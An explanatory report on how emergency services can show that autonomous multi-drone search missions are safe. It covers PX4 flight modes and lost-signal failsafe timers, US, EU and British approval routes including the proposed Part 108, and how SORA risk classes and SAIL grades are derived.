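# Assuring the safety of autonomous small drones in multi-drone emergency response

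## The aircraft, their software and the missions they fly

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. The ones that police, fire and rescue services fly are mostly small multicopters, which hover on several rotors and weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg). On response missions, they search for missing walkers, inspect burning buildings, survey areas after floods and respond to police calls. On many of these flights, software now does most of the steering while a remote pilot supervises, possibly from an office across the city. A few services have started flying several drones at once under one pilot.

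Drones can fall on people, hit one another or get in the way of helicopters. A service that wants to fly them therefore has to show that the aircraft, software and crew together are safe enough for the job. Engineers define assurance as confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To establish it, they need to know what the drones do and which person or piece of software is in control at each moment.

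### What response drones do now

The fastest-growing use in the United States is the drone as first responder, or DFR. The drone sits in a dock, often on the roof of a public building, flies to an emergency call ahead of the patrol car or fire engine, and sends back live video. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones can launch from three docks in as little as 20 seconds to find fleeing suspects or show firefighters a scene before they commit equipment, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Police in Oceanside, California, are adding two drones after a first trial halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

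Some police departments fly drones often. Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026) gives the Orlando police chief's count of more than 900 flights between October 2025 and June 2026, or three or four a day. The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department, which has 13 rooftop launch sites, made more than 10,000 flights in 2025. The trade site DroneXL (2026) ranks that as the most of any US police force.

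Most DFR flights go beyond the remote pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must grant a waiver for this, which is permission to depart from a standing rule. Lipton's article for the digital-rights group EFF, *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026), used FAA records to show that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained such waivers by February 2026, under a process that the FAA had sped up in April 2025. The FAA had granted only 976 in the seven years before that change. Not every police department with a waiver has started a programme. The University of Virginia puts the number of US public safety drone programmes of all kinds at more than 7,000, so most probably still fly the older way, with a pilot on the scene who keeps the aircraft in sight.

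Many DFR flights respond to calls that are not emergencies. EFF cites an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, where drones often flew to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. This matters for safety as well as privacy, because a drone sent to a noise complaint crosses the same streets as one sent to a shooting, with far less benefit to justify the risk.

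Drones are also an established tool for search and rescue, fire and disaster work. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* lists fires, car accidents, missing-person reports and inspections after natural disasters alongside crime. Thermal cameras help crews find people in the dark. MTAS (2026), a Tennessee advisory service for local government, found that most operational police drones in the state had thermal cameras and obstacle avoidance. It also found that a substantial number of agencies had no formal written policy for their drones.

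*NASA Research to Expand UAS Operations for Disaster Response* (Ellis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting aerial images of wildfires as common practice, and fire crews already use drones to light controlled burns from the air. When the paper appeared, NASA still planned to demonstrate, in stages, dropping water or retardant from remotely piloted aircraft and delivering supplies to crews at night or in heavy smoke. These uses are attractive because poor visibility often limits firefighting aircraft to six to eight hours a day.

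### Several drones under one pilot

*The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by two of Skydio's regulatory managers, Player and Stoltz, reports that in September 2025 Las Vegas police got the first approval for one pilot to oversee several Skydio drones. It covers up to four of the company's X10 aircraft. Twelve more public safety agencies got approvals in March 2026. The approvals build on the existing rules for single drones, which keep the aircraft at or below about 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The drones also carry receivers for ADS-B, the radio signal by which many crewed aircraft broadcast their position.

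In practice, the pilot mostly switches from one aircraft to another. A fresh drone replaces one whose battery is running low, or a second drone leaves for a new call while the first flies itself home. One screen shows every aircraft on a map, and a single click can order all of them to pause, descend or return. Player and Stoltz describe no uses in which several drones divide one search between them.

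Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that FAA officials, speaking at a conference for public safety drone users in March 2026, said the agency still reviews public safety flights with several drones per pilot case by case, typically with a limit of about four aircraft. DroneXL interprets the FAA's new process more strongly, as a sign that the agency regards one pilot with four drones as a proven model. By DroneXL's list, 14 organisations, one of them a power utility, had permission for multi-drone flights that month, compared with more than 1,100 that had waivers for single drones. Player and Stoltz give no accident or incident figures. The approvals show that the regulator accepted an argument about the pilot's workload, but a record of safe multi-drone flying will take longer to build.

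Suppose a rescue service has to search sparsely populated ground for a missing person. It sends six drones to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under one crew, each for two hours in total. Few small multicopters can stay up that long on one battery, so each makes several flights with battery changes between them. The search adds up to 12 aircraft-hours. Engineers usually express the chance of a dangerous failure per hour of flight. If every drone has the same chance of failing in any given hour, the chance of a dangerous failure during the search is about 12 times that hourly figure.

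The FAA typically lets one public safety pilot supervise fewer than six drones, though two pilots sharing six would have only three each. There is a precedent for six per pilot in commercial security. *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, in Design & Development Today, describes an approval for Sunflower Labs, whose drones patrol private property, but a guarded site is much more predictable than a hillside at dusk with a helicopter on the way.

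### From the sensors to the remote pilot

Each of the six drones runs several layers of software. The lowest layer reads sensors, such as gyroscopes, a compass and a satellite-navigation receiver, and runs the control loops that use their data. When a gust tips the aircraft, the sensors register the tilt and the loops adjust the motor speeds many times a second to level it.

The autopilot, the low-level flight software, runs these loops. PX4 and ArduPilot are two of the most widely used open-source autopilots (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*). Besides keeping the aircraft stable, the autopilot performs checks before take-off and carries out failsafes, which are automatic responses to a problem, such as landing when the battery is low.

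The mission software, a layer above the autopilot, decides where to fly and what to do next. It often runs on a second onboard computer. In the search, it would work out which strip of ground to cover and send the autopilot a stream of setpoints (target positions or speeds) through the MAVLink messaging protocol.

The ground station is the program on the crew's computer that shows the map, the video and the state of each aircraft. The crew use it to upload plans and send commands. The last layer is the remote pilot, who acts through the ground station or a handheld controller with sticks and switches.

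The flight mode connects the layers. It is a named autopilot state that determines who or what controls the aircraft. Knowing four of PX4's modes is enough to follow most of a response mission. The descriptions below are based on the definitions in PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*.

| PX4 mode | Who or what steers | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| OFFBOARD | Mission software | Follows setpoints that arrive from outside the autopilot |
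| POSCTL (Position) | Remote pilot | Moves with the sticks; when the pilot lets go, brakes and holds its position, even in wind |
| RTL (Return) | Autopilot | Climbs to a safe height, flies home or to another safe point, and lands |
| LAND | Autopilot | Lands immediately |

The autopilot's modes form a state machine, which is a set of named states with rules for moving from one to another. The mission software also has a state machine, with states such as taking off, flying to a waypoint, hovering and landing. On an ordinary leg of the search, the two are consistent. The mission software is in its "flying to waypoint" state, and PX4 is in OFFBOARD mode and carries out the mission software's commands.

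If the pilot sees something on the video and switches to POSCTL, the drone stops and hovers. PX4 has changed state, but the mission software remains in its "flying to waypoint" state unless its programmers made it check for mode changes. If the pilot later selects OFFBOARD again, the aircraft may immediately head for a waypoint the crew had forgotten. PX4 can also switch to RTL when the battery runs low, without input from the pilot or the mission software. The mission software, the autopilot and the pilot can each change what the aircraft does, and each can act on a wrong assumption about what the other two have just done.

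According to PX4's *Offboard Mode*, the autopilot accepts OFFBOARD only after it has received a signal from the outside computer for more than a second, at a rate of two messages a second. It takes control back if the signal stops, as it would if the mission computer froze. PX4 also refuses a mode whose conditions are not met, so a pilot cannot switch to RTL on a drone with no position fix. According to an older edition of PX4's guide to flight modes, moving the sticks switches a multicopter from an autonomous mode to Position mode by default. During the short hover before most failsafe actions, however, moving the sticks does not give the pilot control, and the pilot has to change the mode.

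Confusion of this kind has contributed to crashes. Chambers and colleagues describe a 2020 accident in which unreliable satellite and compass signals made a drone drop out of position control into a mode that only held it level. The operator did not notice the change at first and lost control of the drone, which crashed. In 2022 a commercial drone pilot reportedly lost control after connection trouble following a mode switch, and the drone hit a crewed aircraft that was fighting a wildfire. Two accidents are too few to establish how common the problem is, but Chambers and colleagues later found faults that the developers of a working drone system had missed in its mode changes and failsafes.

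### One lost signal, two timers

The software layers can divide the job of handling a lost radio signal, but this division can easily go wrong. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, developers set PX4's lost-signal failsafe to 60 seconds and the mission software's own failsafe to 20 seconds.

If one of the six drones passes behind a ridge and loses its link to the ground station, it continues along its search line for 20 seconds, covering 200 metres at 10 metres per second. The mission software then reacts, perhaps by making the drone climb or fly back to the last place it had a signal. If the link returns before PX4's 60-second timer runs out, the search continues and the autopilot doesn't intervene. Otherwise, PX4 starts its own response, such as RTL.

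The drone may still not turn for home straight away, because most failsafes begin with a hover of a few seconds, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The hover gives the pilot time to notice and override the failsafe, but a pilot whose only link has failed cannot do so. With a five-second delay, the drone would start back 65 seconds after it lost the signal.

The order in which the two timers expire matters more than the length of either. If a technician shortened the autopilot's timer to 10 seconds and left the mission software's at 20, the drone would already be flying home before the recovery routine could begin. Both settings would look sensible to someone who checked them one at a time.

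PX4 has separate timers for loss of signal from the handheld controller and from the ground station. The controller's timer has to be short because the aircraft keeps flying on the last stick position until the timer runs out, so a setting of 60 seconds makes sense only for the ground-station link. The crew can also set a different response for each loss. If they have chosen RTL for a lost controller and LAND for a lost ground station, and both links fail, PX4 takes the more severe action and lands the drone, whatever is underneath.

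A failsafe can also be switched on and still do nothing. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining battery time falls to the time it needs for the trip. This function needs an estimate of the remaining battery time, which is missing on some common set-ups until someone enters the battery's capacity. Without the estimate, the function never triggers and gives no warning, and the drone has only the simpler failsafe that acts at a fixed battery level, however far from home it is.

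With six aircraft, all of this happens six times. DroneXL reports that on Skydio's system, each drone's automatic return, parachute and emergency landing work independently of the other drones. That contains a fault in one drone, but it helps less when a radio link shared by the whole group fails, because six drones then start to change modes within the same minute.

### Verification, validation, certification, approval and assurance

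Safety engineers and regulators use different terms for the question of whether 20 seconds is a good setting and the question of who has to be convinced that it is.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its stated requirements | A test shows that the mission software reacts 20 seconds after the signal stops |
| Validation | Checking that the requirements fit the real need | Trial flights in hilly country show whether 20 seconds is too short, because ridges often block the signal for longer |
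| Certification | An authority's formal finding that a design meets set standards | An aviation authority issues a type certificate for a drone model |
| Operational approval | Permission for a particular operator to fly in a particular way | The FAA lets Las Vegas police fly up to four drones under one pilot |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Tests, analyses and flight records together persuade a rescue service and its regulator that the six-drone search is safe enough |

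A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the mission software may react at exactly 20 seconds every time and still abandon half the search unnecessarily, because whoever wrote the requirement assumed flat ground.

Ellis and colleagues note that certifying a conventional aircraft often takes five to seven years. Operational approval can be much faster, but unusual operations need a tailored argument that depends on the place, the season and even the time of day. A service approved to search open desert by daylight in June would have to make a new argument to search a forest on a December night.

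## Choosing the approval route and the evidence it demands

A rescue service has to choose which rules its drones will fly under before it gathers evidence, because each route requires different evidence. One route requires little more than a checklist and a signed letter, while another requires years of test flights. The choice depends on the country, whether the operator is a government body, and who makes the aircraft. It also determines whether anyone except the developer has to examine the mission software. The routes that American emergency services use most don't require this outside examination.

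### Part 107 and its waivers

Part 107 is the set of US federal rules for small civil drones. In 2014 the FAA granted the first individual approvals for drones under an earlier law, and two years later it issued Part 107 (FAA, Federal Register, 2026). A pilot who passes a written test can now fly a drone under 55 pounds without asking for permission each time, provided it stays in sight and, in most places, below 400 feet. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate. The pilot must check that it is in a safe condition before take-off, but no government engineer reviews its design or software.

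The six-drone search breaks two of the standard rules. The aircraft will fly out of sight, and Part 107 allows a pilot only one drone at a time. Hiring six pilots would solve only the second problem. The FAA can waive both rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) lists every rule open to a waiver. The applicant has to describe the operation and justify the claim that it is safe.

Public safety organisations can apply for a ready-made combination of waivers. According to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*, this combination lets a crew fly out of sight within one mile of the pilot, without extra observers, and over people and moving vehicles under certain conditions. The article recommends it especially for volunteer fire departments and search and rescue groups. As evidence, the applicant initials each item on the FAA checklist,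 attaches a signed letter explaining that it is a public safety organisation, and describes and justifies the flights. The main protection is shielding, which means flying close to obstacles. The waiver excludes docked drones and drones as first responders.

A circle with a radius of one mile covers about three square miles (8 square kilometres), and a lost person can walk from its centre to its edge in 20 minutes. The crew would have to keep moving the pilot to follow any sizeable search.

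Many applicants also misjudge what the FAA wants. According to Zoldi, FAA safety analyst John Meehan complains that departments treat a waiver as a shortcut when they should be making a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Some ask for a waiver "for safety" when the flight would only move the danger from their officers to bystanders, which the FAA is reluctant to approve.

### Public aircraft and the first-responder waivers

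A county fire or police department can avoid most of Part 107 by flying its drones as public aircraft. US law gives this status to aircraft that a government operates for a governmental function, and lists firefighting, search and rescue, and law enforcement as examples. The flights then come under Part 91, the general operating rules that also apply to crewed aircraft. According to the training site CFI Notebook, public operators decide for themselves whether their aircraft are airworthy and their pilots qualified.

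The agency that wants to fly therefore also judges whether the aircraft is fit to fly. A large state agency may have engineers who can do this properly. A county fire department with six drones probably doesn't, and will mostly rely on what the manufacturer tells it.

Public aircraft must still obey the rules of the air. Section 91.113 requires pilots to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them, which a remote pilot cannot do by eye from an office across the city. The FAA waives this rule for drones as first responders. It offers the faster process only to bodies that count as both public aircraft operators and public safety organisations.

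Applicants choose between two versions of the waiver. According to the FAA's answers to applicants, one covers shielded flights up to 200 feet and the other flights up to 400 feet with equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft. About 87% of departments choose the 200-foot version. The application packet includes a checklist, a form and a sample letter. Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026) describes the packet as a replacement for a much longer approval process.

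The height limit reduces the area the drones can search in 12 aircraft-hours. A camera pointing straight down from 200 feet covers a strip half as wide as it would from 400 feet, so the drones need about twice as many passes to cover the same ground. Flying lower does produce sharper images, which helps when the missing person is lying in undergrowth.

The FAA's list of waivers issued under the faster process has reached 1,600 entries. The typical wait is harder to establish because the records released to EFF give approval and expiry dates but not application dates (DroneXL, 2026). They show only how quickly waivers accumulated. According to Zoldi, the most common causes of delay are agencies filling in the checklist wrongly or forgetting to upload a document, and the FAA puts the application on hold until they fix it.

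The evidence for these waivers mainly concerns avoiding other aircraft. When police in Campbell, California, announced in October 2024 that they had the first approval to fly beyond visual line of sight at night, they credited radar and cameras that monitored the airspace, according to EFF. Such equipment helps a drone avoid a helicopter, but it doesn't show whether the mission software detects a change in the autopilot's flight mode. On this route, the agency remains responsible for checking that.

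An emergency procedure called Special Governmental Interest can also allow flights that the standard rules or a temporary flight restriction would prevent. The FAA's *Emergency Situations* lists search and rescue and firefighting among the operations the procedure may cover. FAA staff handle requests day and night, but Zoldi reports that many agencies discover only during a disaster that they need an account and practice with the system. An approval that arrives within hours leaves no time for testing, so a service that expects to use this procedure needs its safety evidence ready beforehand.

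### Asking for six aircraft per pilot

The FAA still decides case by case how many drones one pilot may supervise, even if the operator has a waiver to fly out of sight. According to Zoldi, Meehan expects applicants to show that going from one aircraft to three does not raise the probability of a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground, and that the crew can maintain communication and awareness as the workload grows. Meehan ruled out a standard template because manufacturers' automation and control screens differ too much.

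The first of these conditions could apply to the risk per hour or the risk per search. Three drones flying for an hour have about three times one drone's chance of a dangerous failure, so an applicant who had to keep the hourly risk constant would need aircraft three times as reliable. If the comparison is per search, six drones working for two hours fly the same 12 aircraft-hours as one drone working for 12 hours. The extra risk then comes from the ways the drones affect one another and the crew. They might collide, or the pilot might be watching one aircraft when another needs help. Zoldi's account doesn't make clear which comparison the FAA uses. A service would be wise to present both, since the second compares equal amounts of searching, but the first shows the risk to people under the flight paths while the drones are flying.

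This is the waiver for which the FAA comes closest to considering the autonomy software. Its analysts set the permitted ratio partly according to how autonomous the aircraft are. However, they work from the applicant's explanation, and Zoldi mentions no code inspection or independent testing.

### Type certification by durability and reliability testing

A manufacturer can ask the FAA to examine the design itself and issue a type certificate. For small drones, this process centres on flight tests of the complete aircraft, known as durability and reliability testing. The manufacturer first describes how and where the drone will operate. It must then fly the drone repeatedly across that whole range of conditions without a crash, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery zone. Once a test aircraft has entered the programme, the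 FAA counts every flight, so the manufacturer cannot exclude failed ones.

In March 2022 the FAA (2022) published criteria of this kind for the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone. Some of them resemble traditional aircraft tests. For example, the adopted criteria require the manufacturer to demonstrate performance, stability and control at a weight at least 5% above the maximum, with no loss of control or loss of flight.

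Other criteria matter more for the six-drone search. The test flights have to cover the intended number of aircraft per pilot, so a manufacturer that wants approval for six has to test with six. The manufacturer must also deliberately cause likely failures, including the loss of the control link and of satellite navigation, and show that the drone stays under control and inside its area. A lost-link test would show whether the mission software reacts before the autopilot, as it should, but only for the timer settings used in that test. If a technician later changed one of them, the result might no longer hold.

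The criteria also require the manufacturer to test all software that could affect safe flight, control every change to it and record its defects. FAA staff review this evidence, so type certification is the one established American route on which outsiders routinely see how a drone's software performs. They see less of how the developers built it, because the drone criteria do not require manufacturers to trace each requirement through design and code to a test, as the FAA expects for airliner software.

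The drawback is that certification can take years. Matternet's M2, a delivery quadcopter, became the first drone to complete the process in September 2022, after about four years. The certificate also ties the manufacturer to an approved design, which is awkward when developers may want to update mission software every few weeks. The operator still needs separate permission for its flights. A rescue service can benefit from a certificate that someone else has already obtained, but it is unlikely to start the process itself.

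### The proposed Part 108

The FAA wants to replace much of this casework with Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than 3,000 comments, then about 800 more after it reopened the consultation in January 2026. In that second round, the FAA asked for further views on which aircraft should broadcast their position and which should give way (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*).

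Part 108 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July. The law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue it. The agency missed an earlier deadline, set by executive order, in April. The description below is of the proposed rule, and the final rule may differ.

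**Airworthiness.** Drones under Part 108 would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would instead accept an aircraft on the basis of industry consensus standards, which are technical standards that manufacturers, operators and other interested parties agree on. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that the FAA would decide which standards are acceptable, and the manufacturer would design and test its aircraft to meet them, then submit a declaration of compliance. The attraction for the regulator, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, is that it would no longer have to examine every case in detail.

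After the sale, the manufacturer would have to keep its test data, a record of the exact design and information about safety problems in service. The FAA could examine these records after an accident, but before the first flight it would mostly depend on the manufacturer's statement that the tests had gone well.

American drone law already lets manufacturers use declarations for some flights over people under Part 107, as eCFR's *Declaration of compliance* sets out. The manufacturer declares that its drone would not injure someone beyond a set severity, a fairly simple physical property that a test laboratory can measure by crashing the drone into a dummy. A declaration that autonomous software will behave properly in every combination of wind, lost signal and low battery is a much broader claim.

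Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. Permits are for lower-risk work and have fixed limits. Public safety counts as "civic interest", for which DLA Piper gives a maximum of 25 active aircraft, each weighing up to 110 pounds. They could fly over areas up to the third of five categories of population density. Six small drones over sparsely populated ground would be well within these limits.

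An operator that exceeds these limits would need a certificate. The FAA would review the operation thoroughly in advance and monitor it more closely afterwards. The operator would need a training programme, validation tests and a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing procedure for finding and dealing with hazards.

The limit of 25 applies to the operator's fleet, not to the number of drones one person may watch. The FAA intends to evaluate proposals for flying multiple drones case by case. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, points to a clause that forbids operators to assign anyone more aircraft than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. A rescue service would therefore still have to justify assigning six drones to one person. The emergency requirement is harder to meet, because someone who can manage six drones flying their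 search lines may struggle with three that have lost their signal at once.

The proposal shifts responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, including training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and step in when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, and the training company Pilot Institute notes that the operator would decide whether its own supervisors were qualified.

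Pilot Institute also describes a design principle called simplified user interaction, which limits how far a coordinator can intervene in the flight. This might prevent some of the confusion that arises when a pilot takes manual control and then hands it back to the mission software. It also makes the software more important, because the coordinator may have neither the controls nor the training to fly the drone by hand.

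**Public safety bodies.** It is less clear what Part 108 would change for the police and fire services themselves. A civic interest permit requires a government contract, which suits a company that flies searches for a county. A department with its own drones could apparently keep flying them as public aircraft, since Nilsson reports that the proposal leaves out flights under Part 91. She also expects existing waivers to expire and their holders to move to Part 108 after a transition period. For a fire department whose Part 91 flights depend on a waiver, the first statement suggests that it could continue as before, while the second implies that it would have to move to Part 108. In April, the FAA confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the existing routes remained available, but this was before the final rule.

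Drones would have to take off from pre-designated locations with controlled access, inside an area that the FAA had approved, and this condition suits searches badly. A dock on the roof of a police station would qualify, but a rescue team usually launches from wherever the missing walker left the car.

The reporting rules could be the most useful part of the proposal for safety engineers. Operators would have to report every drone's flight hours and any unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that take an aircraft outside its authorised area. Dividing the failures by the hours would give a failure rate for each model, which a rescue service can now get only from a manufacturer willing to share it.

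### Europe and Britain

European Union rules sort drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no permission, while the rules treat the most dangerous flights, in the "certified" category, much like crewed aviation. The six-drone search would fall between them, in the "specific" category, mainly because the drones fly out of sight. An operator in this category normally applies to its national aviation authority with a risk assessment.

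The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It assigns the operation a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI, according to the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. A higher SAIL requires more evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025 as an accepted way to meet the legal requirement.

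The SAIL largely determines who assesses the drone's design. In the lower grades, the national authority can generally accept a declaration that the drone meets the technical requirements. At SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design by comparing the manufacturer's design data and test results with technical conditions for medium-risk drones. It records its findings and any limitations in a report that operators can use in their applications. SAIL V and VI require a full type certificate. The same six drones may therefore need an outside review of their software to fly over a town but not to search empty moorland.

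Emergency services in the EU have a further option, similar to public aircraft status in the United States. The EU's basic aviation law does not apply to police, firefighting and search and rescue flights under a member state's control, unless that state decides to apply it. The state must still give due regard to the law's safety aims. A fire brigade's own government, rather than EASA's rules, may therefore decide what evidence the brigade needs. Many services would still benefit from using SORA voluntarily, because it provides a ready-made list of questions for which manufacturers are already preparing answers.

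Britain has used its own version of SORA since April 2025, under the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The CAA also approves outside organisations, called Recognised Assessment Entities for Flightworthiness, to judge whether a drone's design is sound enough for a given SAIL. A manufacturer can have its drone assessed once, and operators can then rely on the result instead of each assembling the technical evidence from scratch. This suits rescue services, which seldom have access to a manufacturer's design files.

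Under the British arrangement, someone outside the manufacturer checks the aircraft, and the regulator doesn't have to employ all the engineers. The arrangement has two weaknesses. The manufacturer is the assessor's customer, so the reliability of the assessment depends heavily on how closely the CAA supervises the assessors. The depth of the assessment also depends on the SAIL, and at a low SAIL an assessor may accept the manufacturer's own statements about its software.

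### The routes side by side

| Route | Who approves | Main evidence | Does an outsider examine the autonomy software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 waiver (US) | FAA | Description of the flights and a safety justification | No; analysts read the applicant's explanation |
| Public aircraft with a first-responder waiver (US) | The agency judges the aircraft; the FAA grants the waiver | Checklist, application form and a way to avoid other aircraft | Only if the agency arranges it |
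| Durability and reliability type certificate (US) | FAA, for the design only | Test flights without serious failures, deliberate faults, software tests and change records | Yes, mainly through test results |
| Part 108 (US, proposed) | FAA accepts the manufacturer's declaration and authorises the operator | Manufacturer's tests against consensus standards; the operator's area and procedures | Not as a routine step before approval |
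| Specific category, lower SAILs (EU) | National authority | SORA and declarations | Usually not |
| Specific category, SAIL IV (EU) | National authority for the flights, EASA for the design | SORA, design data and test results | Yes, by EASA |
| Specific category (Britain) | CAA | British SORA, with an assessor's findings where the manufacturer has them | Sometimes; in more depth at higher SAILs |

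### Should a manufacturer's declaration be enough?

The main argument for declarations is speed. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, argues that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions limits the scale of drone operations and slows innovation. Delay also harms safety, because rescuers keep using an older drone or walk the hillside in the dark while a better one waits four years for a certificate. A long review would hurt small manufacturers most, since they have few products over which to spread its cost.

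However, declarations may not make the process simple for small operators. DroneXL (2025) expected the proposed Part 108 to involve so much paperwork that the average user could not fly under it.

Supporters can also point out that small drones do limited damage. A 2 kg multicopter moving at 10 metres per second has about 100 joules of kinetic energy. If it fell from 200 feet, it would hit the ground with at most 1,200 joules, and air resistance would reduce this. Such an impact can badly injure a person but does far less harm than an aeroplane crash, and over sparsely populated ground the drone will very probably hit nobody.

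This argument gets weaker as the aircraft get bigger. A civic interest permit would allow drones of up to 110 pounds, and the proposal's general speed limit is 87 knots. A drone at both limits would have about 50,000 joules of kinetic energy, 500 times that of the small multicopter in level flight. A drone that would hit the ground with little energy can also still endanger a helicopter crew, because the helicopter's own speed adds to the force of a collision.

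The case against declarations is that no independent party has to examine the software. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* warns electricity and gas companies that manufacturers may influence, or even write, the standards they then declare they have met. The article calls for well-defined standards with independent validation, and its concern is greatest for large, higher-risk aircraft. The trade site Commercial UAV News takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that Part 108 would bring autopilot behaviour, automatic navigation and emergency responses under unprecedented regulatory scrutiny, so that the FAA would in effect be certifying the aircraft's logic.

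Both can be right, because a rule can set requirements for software and let the manufacturer decide whether it has met them. Much then depends on how specific the standards are. If a standard only requires a drone to respond safely to a lost signal, a manufacturer can pass with one test in open country. A better standard would list the combinations of conditions to test, such as a signal lost during a mode change with the battery already low, and require the manufacturer to keep the results.

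Honest manufacturers can also miss faults, as did the developers of the system that Chambers and colleagues examined. One system cannot show how common such errors are, but it suggests that independent review is most needed for the software that connects the mission software, the autopilot and the pilot. A declaration that covers each of these separately could miss faults in the software that connects them.

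For an American county that wants to fly the six-drone search in December 2026, the most likely route is public aircraft status with a first-responder waiver and a separate request to assign several drones to each pilot. Zoldi relays the FAA's advice to call the agency before buying anything, because some departments have chosen aircraft that cannot legally fly the missions they planned. The purchase is also the county's best chance to see evidence about the software. The county can make the contract conditional on lost-signal tests with the exact timer settings it will use, a list of known defects, and advance notice of every update.

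## Setting the safety target and counting the flight hours needed to show it

A rescue service needs a safety target before it can judge whether it has enough evidence. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, provides one in its risk assessment method, SORA. An American county can use that target even though no US rule requires SORA. The current version, 2.5, appeared in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), and the figures below come mainly from the EU edition, EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

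The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid other aircraft by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. The regulators chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does.

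Deaths this rare are impossible to count for a new drone, so SORA works with an earlier and more frequent event, loss of control. EASA defines loss of control as a situation that the crew's contingency procedures cannot handle, or whose outcome depends heavily on luck. Examples include a drone leaving its approved airspace, a crash that the pilot could not prevent and an unplanned emergency shutdown in flight.

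### From the map to a SAIL

After describing the operation, the applicant finds its ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. Suppose each of the six drones measures less than 1 metre diagonally between its blade tips and can reach 25 metres per second. Searching at 10 metres per second would not lower the class, because the table used to find it takes the highest speed the design allows.

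| Ground below | People per square km | Class for a drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Class for a drone up to 3 m and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote (forest, desert, very large fields) | Under 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Lightly populated (small farms) | Under 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Sparsely populated (homes on one-acre plots) | Under 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Suburban | Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 |

Here, "sparsely populated" describes denser areas than it does in ordinary speech. A search over hill farms would normally fall in the "lightly populated" row, which gives class 3. However, the densest part of the area determines the class, and the area includes a safety buffer around its edge that is normally at least as wide as the drones' maximum flying height. If one search line passes within 60 metres of a hamlet, the whole operation may move to class 4.

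The applicant can then subtract points for mitigations, with each point representing roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. Sheltering, where most people below are inside buildings the drone could not penetrate, earns one or two points. Restrictions on when and where the drones fly also earn one or two, as do devices such as parachutes that soften the impact, although these need stronger evidence. Observers who watch the ground for people earn one. A sheltering credit for the hamlet would bring the search back to class 3. The credit would be harder to claim for a hillside full of volunteers, unless they know about the drones and have accepted the risk, because under SORA they are then no longer outsiders. The missing person has not accepted the risk and is still an outsider.

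The next step is to determine the air risk class, which ranges from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to ARC-d, where they are common. Countryside below 500 feet, away from airports and outside controlled airspace, is normally ARC-b. Observers who scan the sky can lower the class by one step, but not to ARC-a. The standard class can be too low for a rescue, because the emergency may also bring a helicopter. EASA warns that special events can invalidate the assumptions about traffic. The applicant must also have a way to avoid the remaining traffic. In ARC-b, this can be as simple as a rapid descent.

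The two classes together give the SAIL:

| Air risk | Ground class 1–2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The search over hill farms, with class 3 and ARC-b, is SAIL II. If it also covers the hamlet without mitigation, it is SAIL III, and a larger or faster drone over the same hamlet makes it SAIL IV. Busier airspace (ARC-c) would also make it SAIL IV, even over empty moorland. Small differences in the assumptions can therefore change the grade by two levels. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), which presents a design from Mälardalen University in Sweden, assumes SAIL IV for a search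 over a sparsely populated area but sets a much stricter limit than SAIL IV requires, at one uncontrolled crash per 10 million hours for each drone.

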